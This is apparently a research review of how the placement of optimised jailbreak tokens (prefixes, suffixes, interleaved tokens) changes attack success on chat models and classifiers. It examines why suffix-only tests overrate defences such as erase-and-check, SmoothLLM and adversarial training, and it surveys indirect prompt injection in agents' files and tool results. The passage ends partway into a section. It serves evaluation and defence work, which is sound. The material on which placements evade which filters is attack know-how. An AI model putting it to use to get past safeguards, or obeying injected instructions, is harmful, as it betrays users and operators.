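The rise on GPT-3.5 is by far the largest in the transfer tests, but much of it may come from an unusually weak suffix. The plain GCG suffix succeeded on 3% of requests on GPT-3.5, while the suffixes from the other three GCG-based attacks succeeded on 13% to 38%. With interleaved tokens, those three attacks succeeded on 40% to 43%, and the scores for all four attacks were fairly close together.

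In a later study, *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) got much better results from plain GCG suffixes, with an average success rate of 43% on GPT-3.5 over three random seeds. They searched for suffixes on Llama 2 instead of Vicuna and used different requests and a different judge, so this figure is not directly comparable to the 3%. Still, it suggests that 3% is not the normal success rate for transferred suffixes.

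All 388 tests of the suffix used the same string, so they measure that string precisely but give little information about what another search would have found. Several independent searches for each placement would show whether the 48-point gap is typical.

On the three newer closed models, the attacks rarely succeeded in either position. Across all four attacks, the highest interleaved score was 6.7%, for GCG-Hij on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1.5% for the suffix. Interleaved placement scored higher in 9 of the 12 comparisons on these models, but most of the differences amounted to a few requests. Some of those successes could be judging errors or replies the model would have given anyway, because there was no human check or test of the plain requests.

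Jeong and colleagues write that their universal tokens work on most of the new requests and transfer effectively to unseen models. Their figures support this for Vicuna, the model they ran the search on, and to some extent for GPT-3.5, but not for GPT-4o or either Gemini model.

### Tests on newer models

As of December 2026, these transfer tests appear to be the only published ones that vary the position of GCG tokens on chat models from 2025 or later. The open models in both position studies date from 2024 or earlier, so neither study shows how much position matters when an attacker has full access to a newer model.

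Researchers have attacked newer models with suffixes alone. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports successful attacks on OpenAI's 2025 open model gpt-oss-20b, and says that attacks made with current versions of GCG transfer poorly between models. Xiao and colleagues cite SlotGCG as work on insertion points but test only suffixes. Their plain GCG suffixes succeeded on 45% of requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the near-zero scores on Gemini 2.5 Pro do not mean that every recent closed model resists transferred attacks.

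Other recent experiments vary position but don't test GCG on a chat model. The three-position test in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* used a text classifier. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) moves the request itself through a long harmless text and finds that models comply most often when the request comes first and much less often when it comes last. That experiment uses no optimised tokens, so it cannot show where an attacker should put them.

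Cost is one reason for the gap. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that jailbreak tests should cover many versions of each attack, but it leaves GCG to future work and omits closed frontier models because testing every version is expensive.

Small open models would take much less compute to test. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), 250 steps of standard GCG with a suffix succeeded on 11 of 22 requests on the 2025 model Qwen3-1.7B. A different position could succeed on some or all of the other 11.

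## Why position changes what an attack does

A chat model processes text in one direction, so only tokens before a request can change how the model represents it. A suffix has other advantages, because the model can draw on the whole request when it represents the suffix, and the reply starts only a few tokens later. Experiments show that GCG suffixes work mainly through the template tokens just before the reply. Prefixes may work differently, judging by the attention measurements of Eddoubi and colleagues, but the experiments that would settle this have so far covered only suffixes.

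### What each token can affect

A language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called a representation, and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens. Chat models use causal attention, which means that the model updates a token using only that token and the ones before it. Leaving out some scaling steps, the update for token j is

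new representation = old representation + change computed from token j alone + Σ w(j, i) × transformed representation of token i

where the sum runs over every token i up to and including j. The attention weight w(j, i) is a number between 0 and 1, and the weights for each token j add up to 1. A layer has several sets of these weights, called heads. The sum is the only place where information passes from one token to another.

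The model predicts each new token from the final representation of the token before it. It therefore predicts the first word of a reply from that representation of the chat template's last token.

Suppose a prompt has six tokens: the request "Share the soup recipe", one adversarial token A, and one template token, END, that closes the user's turn and opens the reply. (Real templates usually have several tokens there.)

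| Placement | Prompt | Tokens that A can change | Tokens that can change A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | A Share the soup recipe END | Share, the, soup, recipe, END | None |
| Infix | Share the A soup recipe END | soup, recipe, END | Share, the |
| Suffix | Share the soup recipe A END | END | Share, the, soup, recipe |

When A is a suffix, it doesn't change how the model represents the four words of the request in any layer, so a suffix search can store the results for the request and reuse them. Until the reply begins, A can affect only END.

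A has more ways to affect END when it is a prefix. It can change END directly, and it can also change "recipe" in one layer, which can then change END in the next.

A prefix also has a disadvantage. The model computes the prefix's representation without the request, so a tester who reuses one prefix with many requests gets the same representation each time, whereas a suffix's representation changes with the request before it. GCG still chooses a prefix to suit a particular request, because the loss depends on the whole prompt.

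Causal attention does not determine whether prefixes or suffixes work better. All five models in the prefix study use it, yet suffixes worked much better on Mistral and prefixes worked better on Qwen. That difference must have another cause, such as the models' training, their templates or random variation in the searches.

### How suffixes work

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) investigated which later tokens a GCG suffix acts through. They worked mostly with Gemma-2-2B, a small chat model from Google, and checked some results on small Qwen and Llama models.

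In one experiment, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention to the adversarial suffix from one group of later tokens at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked it from the closing template tokens. Blocking it from other groups, such as the opening words of the reply, only occasionally stopped an attack.

The model's design guarantees part of this result. Before the reply starts, only the template tokens can receive information from the suffix. If that information is blocked, the model predicts its first word almost as if the suffix were missing, so it usually refuses.

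The researchers therefore repeated the test with the first word of the reply already filled in as "Sure", and nearly all the attacks still failed. When they filled in a whole compliant opening, blocking the link still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. So the template tokens must pass on more than a compliant first word.

Another experiment paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request. It copied what attention had added to the template tokens in the successful attack into the failed one, without changing the failed prompt. This made the model comply in most cases.

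They then measured how much the suffix contributes to the last template token. Let y be everything that attention adds to that token in one layer, and y(T) the part that comes from a group of tokens T. The dominance score of T is

D(T) = (y(T) · y) / (y · y)

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The scores of all the groups add up to 1. Here is an invented example with representations of only two numbers.

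| Source | Contribution | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|
| Request | (1, 0) | 3/25 = 0.12 |
| Suffix | (2, 3) | 18/25 = 0.72 |
| Other tokens | (0, 1) | 4/25 = 0.16 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 1 |

On 30 harmful requests, GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times those of five other kinds of suffix, including random words, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. The request's own contribution shrank. All the suffixes were about 20 tokens long and in the same position, so being next to the template cannot explain the difference.

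Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation across 350 suffixes was 0.55 in layer 20, where it was among the strongest, and 0.62 in a smaller test on Qwen. The pattern held even among prompts the model refused, so it does not simply reflect which attacks succeeded.

Two interventions suggest that the link is causal. In one, Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. On test sets built to have a 60% attack success rate, the rate fell to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two points.

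In the other, they changed GCG's loss to reward attention from the template tokens to the suffix. The resulting attack, GCG-Hij, is one of those that Jeong and colleagues later combined with interleaving. The average share of requests a suffix worked on rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen.

This is strong evidence about how GCG suffixes work on these models. But the researchers never moved a suffix, so they did not measure how much of its effect depends on being next to the template.

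### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template when they decide whether a request is safe. They think this is a key reason why simple attacks work.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern later in a conversation. Partway through a model's reply, the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open its turn. The model's representations of those tokens separated harmful from harmless content much better than its representations of the reply's own words did. This held for Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, among others.

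Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate processes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two directions in a model's representations, which are patterns of numbers that change its behaviour when added. Adding the harmfulness direction could make the model class a harmless instruction as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing how it classed the instruction. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the model starts its reply.

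An attack could therefore interfere with the judgement, the refusal or both, and its position may limit which of these it can affect. A suffix cannot change any sign of harm in the model's representations of the request's words. It can only keep that information from having its usual effect on the template tokens and the reply, which would fit the shrinking contribution that Ben-Tov and colleagues measured. A prefix could change the representations of the request's words. To find out whether prefixes do this, researchers could measure both directions at the request and at the template, once with the adversarial tokens before the request and once with them after it.

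### Scoring slots by attention

Jeong and colleagues built on the suffix research to predict which slots an attacker could use best. Their Vulnerable Slot Score measures how strongly the closing template tokens attend to tokens inserted at a slot. For k tokens inserted at slot s, it is

VSS(s) = (1/k) Σ A(c, a)

where A(c, a) is the attention weight from template token c to inserted token a. The sum covers every closing template token, every inserted token at that slot, and every head in the upper half of the model's layers.

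Suppose a tester inserts two tokens after "the" in the soup request. If one template token gives them weights of 0.10 and 0.06, and another gives them 0.12 and 0.08, the total is 0.36 and the score is 0.18. A real score adds up such weights over many heads and layers.

In the slot scan, slots with higher scores tended to end with lower losses. The researchers report this negative correlation but do not give its typical size in the text. They measured both loss and attention after optimisation, so good slots may attract attention, or a successful search may produce tokens that attract it. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the dominance of suffixes grew during the search, which makes the second explanation plausible for at least part of the correlation.

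Jeong and colleagues also compared each request's scores before and after 100 steps of optimisation. For most requests, the correlation was between 0.4 and 0.9. They concluded that the weak slots come largely from the request, not the search. This is consistent with the growth in attention that Ben-Tov and colleagues saw, because attention to all the slots can rise while their ranking stays much the same.

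The correlations vary widely, though. At 0.9, the starting scores account for about 81% of the variation in the final ones, but at 0.4 they account for only 16%. Stable attention is also weaker evidence than stable vulnerability, because the request and the template do not change during a search, so some slots may attract attention whatever tokens they hold. It would be better to check whether the scores before optimisation predict the final losses, since an attacker has only those scores when choosing slots.

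SlotGCG also measures the score in a single run of the model, with a probe token in every slot, whereas the scan tested one slot at a time. The probes take attention from one another and break up the request, so the two versions may rank the slots differently. Still, SlotGCG worked better with attention from the upper half of the layers than from the lower half or from random layers, which is some evidence that the score is useful.

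To remove the effect of the search, Jeong and colleagues also added 20 random tokens to requests for Llama 2, either spread out according to the slot scores or all at the end. Over 100 trials, the spread-out tokens changed the model's most likely first word 30% of the time, compared with 6% for tokens at the end. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of all possible first words moved, was 1.20 for the spread-out tokens and 0.10 for tokens at the end.

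This is expected with causal attention, because tokens inside a request can affect how the model processes every word after them. But a large change in the output is not necessarily a change towards compliance, and neither this test nor the main experiment included a comparison with randomly chosen slots.

### Why successful prefixes get less attention

The prefix study complicates this account. For successful attacks, Eddoubi and colleagues measured the average attention in each layer from the words of the reply to the adversarial tokens and to the request. With suffixes, the adversarial tokens received more attention in the later layers, as earlier work had found. With prefixes, the request received more attention than the adversarial tokens in most layers, even though the attacks worked. Prefixes received more attention in the early layers than in the later ones. The researchers report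 the same trend on all five models.

Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that the link between attention and attack success depends on position, and that studies restricted to the middle and later layers give an incomplete picture. This is compatible with the slot scores because the two studies measured different things. Jeong and colleagues compared slots with one another, using attention from the template tokens. Eddoubi and colleagues compared adversarial tokens with the request, using attention from the reply, and looked only at successful attacks. The template tokens could attend strongly to a prefix that the reply attends to only weakly.

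Causal attention could also explain how both findings hold. Suppose that in a late layer, 5% of END's attention goes to the prefix A and 60% goes to "recipe", and that in an earlier layer "recipe" took half of its own content from A. If attention simply mixed representations in these proportions, 30% of what END receives would come from A through "recipe", six times as much as it receives from A directly. Measuring attention in the late layer would attribute nearly all of that to the request.

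If prefixes work this way, the Vulnerable Slot Score will underrate slots near the front, because it counts only direct attention from the template tokens. Calculating the score from the lower layers instead would not help, because it would still leave out the prefix's indirect effect through the request.

Repeating the suffix study's blocking experiment with prefixes could settle the question. A tester would take successful prefixes, block attention to them from one group of tokens at a time, and count how many attacks fail.

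| Attention to the prefix that the tester blocks | Expected if the prefix acts directly on the template tokens | Expected if the prefix acts through the request |
|---|---|---|
| From the template tokens | Most attacks fail | Most attacks still work |
| From the request | Most attacks still work | Most attacks fail |

If each block on its own stopped most attacks, the prefix would need both routes. If neither did, one route might make up for the other, and the tester would have to block both together. The tester should also run the blocks on harmless requests with a prefix, to check that they do not stop attacks merely by garbling the replies.

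A copying experiment could test whether a prefix attack works by changing the representations of the request's words. The tester would save those representations from a successful attack and copy them into a run where neutral filler of the same length replaces the prefix, so that the words keep their positions. If the model then complied, the changed representations would be enough to explain the attack. The same experiment with a suffix would have no effect, because a suffix leaves those representations unchanged.

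Neither experiment requires a new search if the successful strings are still available. Qwen would be the most informative model to test first, because prefixes outperformed suffixes on that model.

### Why classifiers favour the suffix

The argument that the suffix should be strongest is simpler for classifiers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* studies language models with an added component that predicts a label, such as "positive review", from the last token's representation. Changes earlier in the text can reach that token only through attention, so the researchers expect them to have less effect. As they expected, success rates in their test of three positions were highest for the suffix and lowest for the prefix.

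The argument applies only partly to chat models. In the classifier test, a suffix comes at the end of the text, so the classifier predicts the label from one of the attacker's own tokens. A chat model also predicts its first word from the last token, but that token belongs to the template, and the user's tokens can affect it only through attention. An ordinary user therefore has less control than the attacker in the classifier test, wherever they place the attack in the request.

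The distance between a prefix and the end of the input may matter too. The film reviews had at least 100 tokens, so a prefix was far from the end, while a typical AdvBench request has about 16 tokens. The classifier attack also ran for only ten rounds, compared with the 500 steps of a standard GCG search, and so short a run may have favoured the position with the most direct effect.

Attention can still carry a lot of information from earlier tokens. The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, repairing the last token's representation in one layer does not protect a classifier, because the next layer brings in the changes from other attacked tokens. To measure how much of the suffix's advantage comes from controlling the last token, a tester could add a few fixed tokens after every review, retrain the classifier on that format, and attack all three positions again.

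## Defences that a suffix-only test makes look stronger

A suffix-only test misleads most when the defence was also designed for suffixes. Training classifiers against GCG suffixes gave them little protection against adversarial tokens at the front of the input. A correction applied to the last 20 tokens of film reviews cut the success rate of suffix attacks by 71 percentage points, but that of prefix attacks by only two. One input filter stopped every GCG suffix but failed on about half of the requests when the adversarial tokens were interleaved with the text. Another filter stopped both kinds of attack.

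### Adversarial training on suffixes

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to a model's training data, labelled with the correct answers. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers this way in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Most of their results are for Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews, and deciding in which of two conversations a chatbot was more harmless.

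In each round of training, the researchers ran GCG on 200 texts, using ten-token suffixes, and added the attacked texts to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts, up to 80% of them from the pool. They always ran GCG against the latest version of the model, and increased the number of search steps from 8 to 64 during training.

Adversarial training worked well against suffixes. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The protection also extended to GCG searches of 128 steps, twice the longest used in training, and to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a string one token at a time. These are sensible checks on whether a defence generalises, but both attacks put their tokens at the end.

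Howe and colleagues then ran GCG at two other positions. The first was 90% of the way through the part of the prompt that differs between examples, so in a 200-token email, about 20 tokens of the email would follow the attack. Larger models kept most of their robustness at this position. Smaller ones improved more slowly as training went on, or stopped improving.

In the second position, the front, no model of any size reliably benefited from the training. The researchers ran the prefix attack with only one random seed because it takes more compute, so this result is less certain than the infix one. They report a similar pattern for other combinations of models and tasks, though results also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, handled a change of position when detecting spam but not when comparing conversations.

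One explanation is that the models partly learned where attacks usually appear. When the researchers trained small models on suffixes of random tokens, without any gradient search, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%. They suspect that these models learned something simple from seeing unexpected suffixes. A model that has learned to discount strange text at the end of a prompt would not necessarily discount it at the front. Jia and Liang suspected much the same of their reading system in 2017.

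The obvious remedy is to train on attacks at several positions. Howe and colleagues trained only on suffix attacks, so their experiment does not show whether this would close the gap or how much it would reduce robustness to suffix attacks.

A model that training does not protect against adversarial prefixes is not necessarily especially vulnerable to them. If prefixes rarely worked before training, they might still be a minor threat afterwards. To judge this, an evaluator needs the attack success rate at each position with and without the defence.

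### Correcting the end of the text

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* gives those rates for one film-review classifier, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The defence adds a small trained correction to the representations of the last 20 tokens, in one layer halfway through the model, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

To train the correction, the researchers disturb the representations of those 20 tokens in whatever direction most increases the classifier's error, which takes less computation than searching for real tokens. The correction learns to keep the classifier's answer right despite the disturbance. As the researchers increased the number of corrected tokens from one to 20, the success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 61% to 26%.

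They then repeated the three-position GCG test with the defence in place, with these results.

| Position of the attack | No defence | With the defence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 97% | 26% | −71 points |
| Infix, 90% of the way through | 58% | 34% | −24 points |
| Prefix | 26% | 24% | −2 points |

The suffix is by far the strongest attack position on the undefended model, which is the best evidence in these studies that attacking from the end can be the right choice. Once the defence is added, the infix is the strongest position. An evaluator who kept using suffixes because they had worked best on the original model would report a 26% success rate, although an attack at another position succeeds 34% of the time.

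It is less certain that the worst position changed than that the defence protected some positions more than others. The test used 100 reviews, and the infix and suffix results differ by only about eight, which could be chance. With a version of the defence that needs less computation, which the researchers use in their main comparison, the suffix rate is 33%, almost the same as the infix rate here. But chance could hardly explain why the defence helped so much more against suffixes than against prefixes.

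An attacker who can try all three positions on each review would succeed on between 34% and 84% of reviews, depending on how much the successes overlap. The suffix score of 26% is below that range.

The correction covers only the last 20 tokens, which may explain part of the infix result. In a 300-token text, 30 tokens follow an attack placed 90% of the way through, so all ten adversarial tokens fall outside the corrected section. In a 100-token text, only ten tokens follow it, so the whole attack is corrected. Splitting the results by text length would show whether the protection weakens when the attack falls outside the corrected section. Some protection should remain, because the attack still has to influence the final tokens, which are corrected.

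Testing only suffix attacks can also distort comparisons between defences. The same paper uses only these attacks to compare two other methods. Latent adversarial training (LAT), as the researchers ran it, disturbs the representations of the last 20 tokens during training, while continuous adversarial training (CAT) can disturb every token in the text.

| Model | Suffix success rate with LAT | Suffix success rate with CAT |
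|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 8% |

LAT does better on all three models, but the test uses the position LAT trained on. CAT might do better against prefixes. The researchers tried other attack positions only against their own defence, so the table doesn't show which method protects a classifier better overall. They leave testing against attacks that exploit knowledge of the defended section for future work.

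### What erase-and-check guarantees

Some defences inspect the prompt instead of changing the model. Kumar and colleagues designed one called erase-and-check, with a separate mode for each of their three threat models. It uses a safety filter, a second model that labels text as harmful or safe. Erase-and-check deletes some tokens from the prompt, runs the filter on what remains, and repeats this with other deletions. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels the original or any shortened version as harmful.

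Suppose the restaurant's filter recognises "Share the soup recipe" as a request to refuse, and an attacker sends "Share the soup recipe A B". In suffix mode, erase-and-check deletes tokens from the end, one at a time. The first deletion leaves "Share the soup recipe A", and the second leaves the plain request, which the filter catches. This works whichever tokens the attacker chose for A and B, because both are deleted.

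If the adversarial tokens are interleaved with the request, as in "A Share the soup B recipe", deleting from the end never produces the plain request. The filter may still catch one of the versions it checks, but the guarantee no longer applies.

The other two modes cover more positions by checking more deletions. The last column shows the number of checks for a 36-token prompt (for example, a 16-token request with 20 adversarial tokens) when erase-and-check deletes up to 20 tokens.

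| Mode | What it deletes | Attacks covered | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Tokens from the end | A suffix | 21 |
| Insertion | Every possible block | One block anywhere | 531 |
| Infusion | Every possible set of tokens | Tokens scattered anywhere | About 55 billion |

In each mode, if the filter catches a request without adversarial tokens, erase-and-check is guaranteed to catch it with them, as long as the number of added tokens doesn't exceed the maximum number of deletions. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain requests. This was 92% when Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter and 100% when they used a small classifier they trained for the task.

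These rates are the same in all three modes, so a reader who sees only "92% guaranteed" cannot tell which attacks the figure covers without also knowing the mode and the maximum number of deletions. With the small classifier, the insertion mode took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover blocks of up to 30 tokens. The infusion mode took 28 seconds to cover six scattered tokens, while a standard GCG attack uses 20.

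More checks also create more chances to reject a harmless prompt. With Llama 2 as the filter, accuracy on safe prompts fell faster in insertion mode than in suffix mode as the maximum number of deletions rose. The small classifier lost less accuracy, partly because its training data included shortened versions of safe prompts.

Kumar and colleagues also built a faster version with no guarantee. At each step, it deletes the token whose removal most increases the filter's harm score. With nine deletions, it caught more than 94% of requests with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The method does not depend on position, but the reported test used only suffixes.

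### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

Another defence, SmoothLLM, relies on the fact that small changes often break GCG suffixes. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which replies are harmful. SmoothLLM then returns one of the replies that agree with the majority verdict. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, so a defender can use SmoothLLM without knowing where the adversarial tokens are.

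Without a defence, GCG suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests for Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of each prompt and replaced characters at random. It also made the models less accurate on ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

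Robey and colleagues also derive how often the defence should work. They assume that a suffix fails whenever at least k of its characters change. Let α be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. With N copies, the probability that SmoothLLM stops the attack is

P(stopped) = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t)

where the sum runs over every t from N/2, rounded up, to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

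With five copies and α = 0.8, the attack fails on at least three copies 94% of the time. With α = 0.3, this happens only 16% of the time. Majority voting therefore turns a moderate difference in fragility into a large difference in protection.

The formula does not depend on the position of the adversarial tokens. When SmoothLLM replaces characters at random, α depends on the length of the prompt, the number of adversarial characters and k. The result would also apply to a prefix or to interleaved tokens if they were as fragile as a suffix. But Robey and colleagues measured fragility on suffixes, and attacks that place tokens elsewhere might still work after more characters are changed.

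### Interleaved tokens against existing defences

Jeong and colleagues used 50 requests to test suffixes and interleaved tokens against these defences and several others. These are the success rates for plain GCG, after people checked the replies.

| Defence | Suffix | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, suffix mode | 0% | 52% |
| Erase-and-check, reduced infusion mode | 24% | 70% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing characters | 44% | 86% |
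| SmoothLLM, inserting characters | 22% | 76% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing a block of characters | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% |
| RPO | 32% | 30% |
| SafeDecoding | 8% | 10% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 16% | 16% |

The first row shows the effect of matching the test to the defence. Erase-and-check deleted up to 20 tokens from the end, enough to remove the whole suffix, so a score near 0% was almost certain with a good filter. The 52% for interleaved tokens does not violate the guarantee, because the suffix mode never covered them. The 0% is a correct result for suffixes, but it does not show that the defence stops GCG in general.

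The second row provides little evidence about the full infusion mode, because Jeong and colleagues deleted at most two tokens at a time and tried 20 random patterns per prompt. A 36-token prompt has 666 ways to delete one or two tokens, so this version would check about 3% of them. The guarantee does not apply to a 20-token attack in either placement, because so few tokens are deleted.

The perplexity filter stopped both attacks. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, here GPT-2, and GCG strings look like gibberish wherever they appear. This suggests that the filter's success depends little on the string's position. It does depend on the kind of attack, since Kumar and colleagues point out that the readable strings produced by the AutoDAN attacks can get past such filters.

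Position also made little difference to plain GCG against the last three defences. RPO adds optimised protective text to the prompt, SafeDecoding changes how the model chooses the tokens of its reply, and Llama-Guard-3 is a separate safety classifier. With the three variants of GCG, interleaving changed the success rate by −4 to +10 points against RPO, +4 to +18 against SafeDecoding, and +2 to +8 against Llama-Guard-3. The large gains came against the two defences that delete or alter the user's text.

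Jeong and colleagues report in their abstract that interleaved tokens have an average advantage of 42 points under input filters. Across all nine rows and the four GCG-based attacks, the average gain is 29 points. Neither average is very informative, because the gain depends heavily on the defence.

### Why SmoothLLM did worse in the second study

SmoothLLM performed much worse in Jeong and colleagues' tests than in the original tests, even against suffixes. When SmoothLLM replaced characters, the suffix attack succeeded on 44% of requests, whereas Robey and colleagues reported rates below 1%. The settings differ somewhat. Jeong and colleagues used six copies of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters.

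How each team ran its search probably matters too. Robey and colleagues optimised suffixes on an undefended model and then applied SmoothLLM. Jeong and colleagues applied SmoothLLM during the search, which stopped only when a prompt got past it and GPT-4 accepted the reply. Because SmoothLLM makes random changes, a search that checks prompts repeatedly can succeed by luck. If Jeong and colleagues counted each success without retesting the prompt, their scores would overstate how often the finished prompts work, for both placements.

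This procedure also explains why some attacks in the paper did better with a defence than without one. According to Jeong and colleagues, the defence blocked some of the weak attacks that would otherwise have ended the search too early, so the search continued and found better ones. An evaluator therefore cannot measure how much the defence helped by subtracting the defended score from the undefended one.

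The comparison between placements is more useful, since both went through the same procedure. Jeong and colleagues suggest that interleaved tokens resist SmoothLLM because some can still work when the defence changes others. That is plausible, but interleaving also raised plain GCG's success rate by 20 to 28 points on the Llama models with no defence. Part of the 42 to 54 point gain against SmoothLLM may therefore come from the attack being stronger rather than less fragile.

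A tester could separate these explanations by taking requests on which both placements succeed without a defence, changing increasing numbers of characters at random, and recording how many changes it takes to stop each attack. This would estimate k for each placement. If interleaved attacks kept working after more changes than suffix attacks did, the original fragility measurements would not apply to them.

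Human review changes the size of the gain but not its direction. When SmoothLLM replaced a block of characters, GPT-4 counted 62% of suffix attacks and 96% of interleaved ones as successful, compared with 24% and 76% after human review. According to Robey and colleagues, one source of such errors is that heavy changes can make a model reply that the question is a series of unrelated words, which some judges count as a successful attack.

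### Checking which position a defence assumes

Before testing a defence, an evaluator should identify where it assumes the adversarial tokens will be. This assumption may be built into the defence's procedure, come from its training data, or appear only in the experiments used to justify it.

| Defence | Where the assumption lies | What the suffix test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on suffixes | Training examples | Whether the model resists attacks elsewhere |
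| Correction of the last 20 tokens | Tokens that it corrects | Whether it limits attacks that start earlier |
| Erase-and-check, suffix mode | Tokens that it deletes | Whether the filter catches requests it cannot restore |
| SmoothLLM | Measurements of fragility | Whether other placements break as easily |
| Perplexity filter | No clear assumption | Whether scores really are similar elsewhere |

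If a defence relies on adversarial tokens being at the end of the prompt, its evaluation needs at least one attack optimised for a different position. Moving a suffix that was optimised for the end to that position would be a weaker test.

The evaluator should also attack the undefended model at the same positions, then compare the highest success rates with and without the defence. For the film-review classifier, the defence lowered the highest rate from 97% (at the end) to 34% (at the infix position), a drop of 63 percentage points. A suffix-only test would show a drop of 71 points.

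## Choosing which positions to test

A test should cover the positions the attacker can use, which depend on who writes each part of the prompt. If the attacker writes the whole user message, a reasonable minimum is four placements: a prefix, a block in the middle, a suffix and one interleaved arrangement. For 100 requests, running three full GCG searches per request at each placement takes about 307 million trial prompts. A staged test that first searches every placement on a small sample of requests, then concentrates on the strongest placements, takes less than half as many.

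### What the attacker controls

An evaluator should write down the threat model before choosing positions, because an attacker can place tokens only in text that they control. Most prompts have several authors. The developer writes the system prompt, the user writes the message, and strangers may have written the web pages or files that the model reads.

| Attacker | Text they control | Positions to test |
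|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot user | The user message | Any slot in the request |
| Author of a page, email or file that the model reads | One passage | Slots in that passage, in each place it could appear |
| Someone running an open model | The whole prompt and the start of the reply | Any slot, and the start of the reply |

Suppose a restaurant's chatbot reads customer reviews before answering questions. An attacker who writes one review can put tokens at its start, middle or end, but not before the user's question or after the next customer's review. For this attacker, a prefix is text at the start of the review. Testing tokens right before the model's reply would be fair only if the attacker's review could come last.

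Testing a position the attacker can't control can change the score a lot. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of language models that write compliance documents, compares instructions hidden in a source document with instructions appended to the prompt. The hidden instructions succeeded 57.0% of the time and the appended ones 73.2%. For attempts to override the model's task, the rates were 37% and 58%. A company worried only about tampered source documents would overestimate its risk if it used the rates for appended instructions.

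### Instructions hidden in documents and tool results

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. The main targets are agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a file system. Most studies of injection use readable instructions instead of optimised tokens. Their results may not carry over to GCG strings, but they do show which positions a test of documents and tool results should cover.

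In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues placed the same instruction at the start, middle or end of the files, messages and web pages that agents read during 30 long tasks. A script checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers counted only runs in which the agent had read the instruction.

| Type of task | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
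| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

The end position had the highest success rate each time, but its lead over the start ranged from 0.4 to 11.7 percentage points. The largest lead came from the older model, so these figures don't show whether the type of task or the model caused this variation.

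The kind of source mattered more than the position within it. GPT-5.4 followed instructions in a project's README or TODO file 2.6 times as often as the same instructions in code or data files. GPT-4o followed instructions in web pages and reviews 55% to 64% of the time, and those in emails 19% to 36% of the time. The sources that left a model most vulnerable also differed between models. Testing three positions in a single type of file would miss most of this variation.

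The best placement is hard to predict. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose one placement for each tool-use attack, its choices succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for a simple frequency-based ranking of the sources. This is a reason to choose positions using a small trial run rather than a model's advice.

A comparison of positions also needs an attack that sometimes works. Three standard injection templates never succeeded against GPT-5.4 on 30 test cases. An instruction written by a trained attack model, inserted at the same positions, succeeded on a third of those cases. A tester using only the templates would have measured a 0% success rate at every position and might have concluded that position made no difference.

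An agent may finish its task before it reaches the hidden instruction. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 20 tasks, each designed to take three tool calls, and varied which call's result contained the instruction. The last column below excludes runs that ended before the agent reached it.

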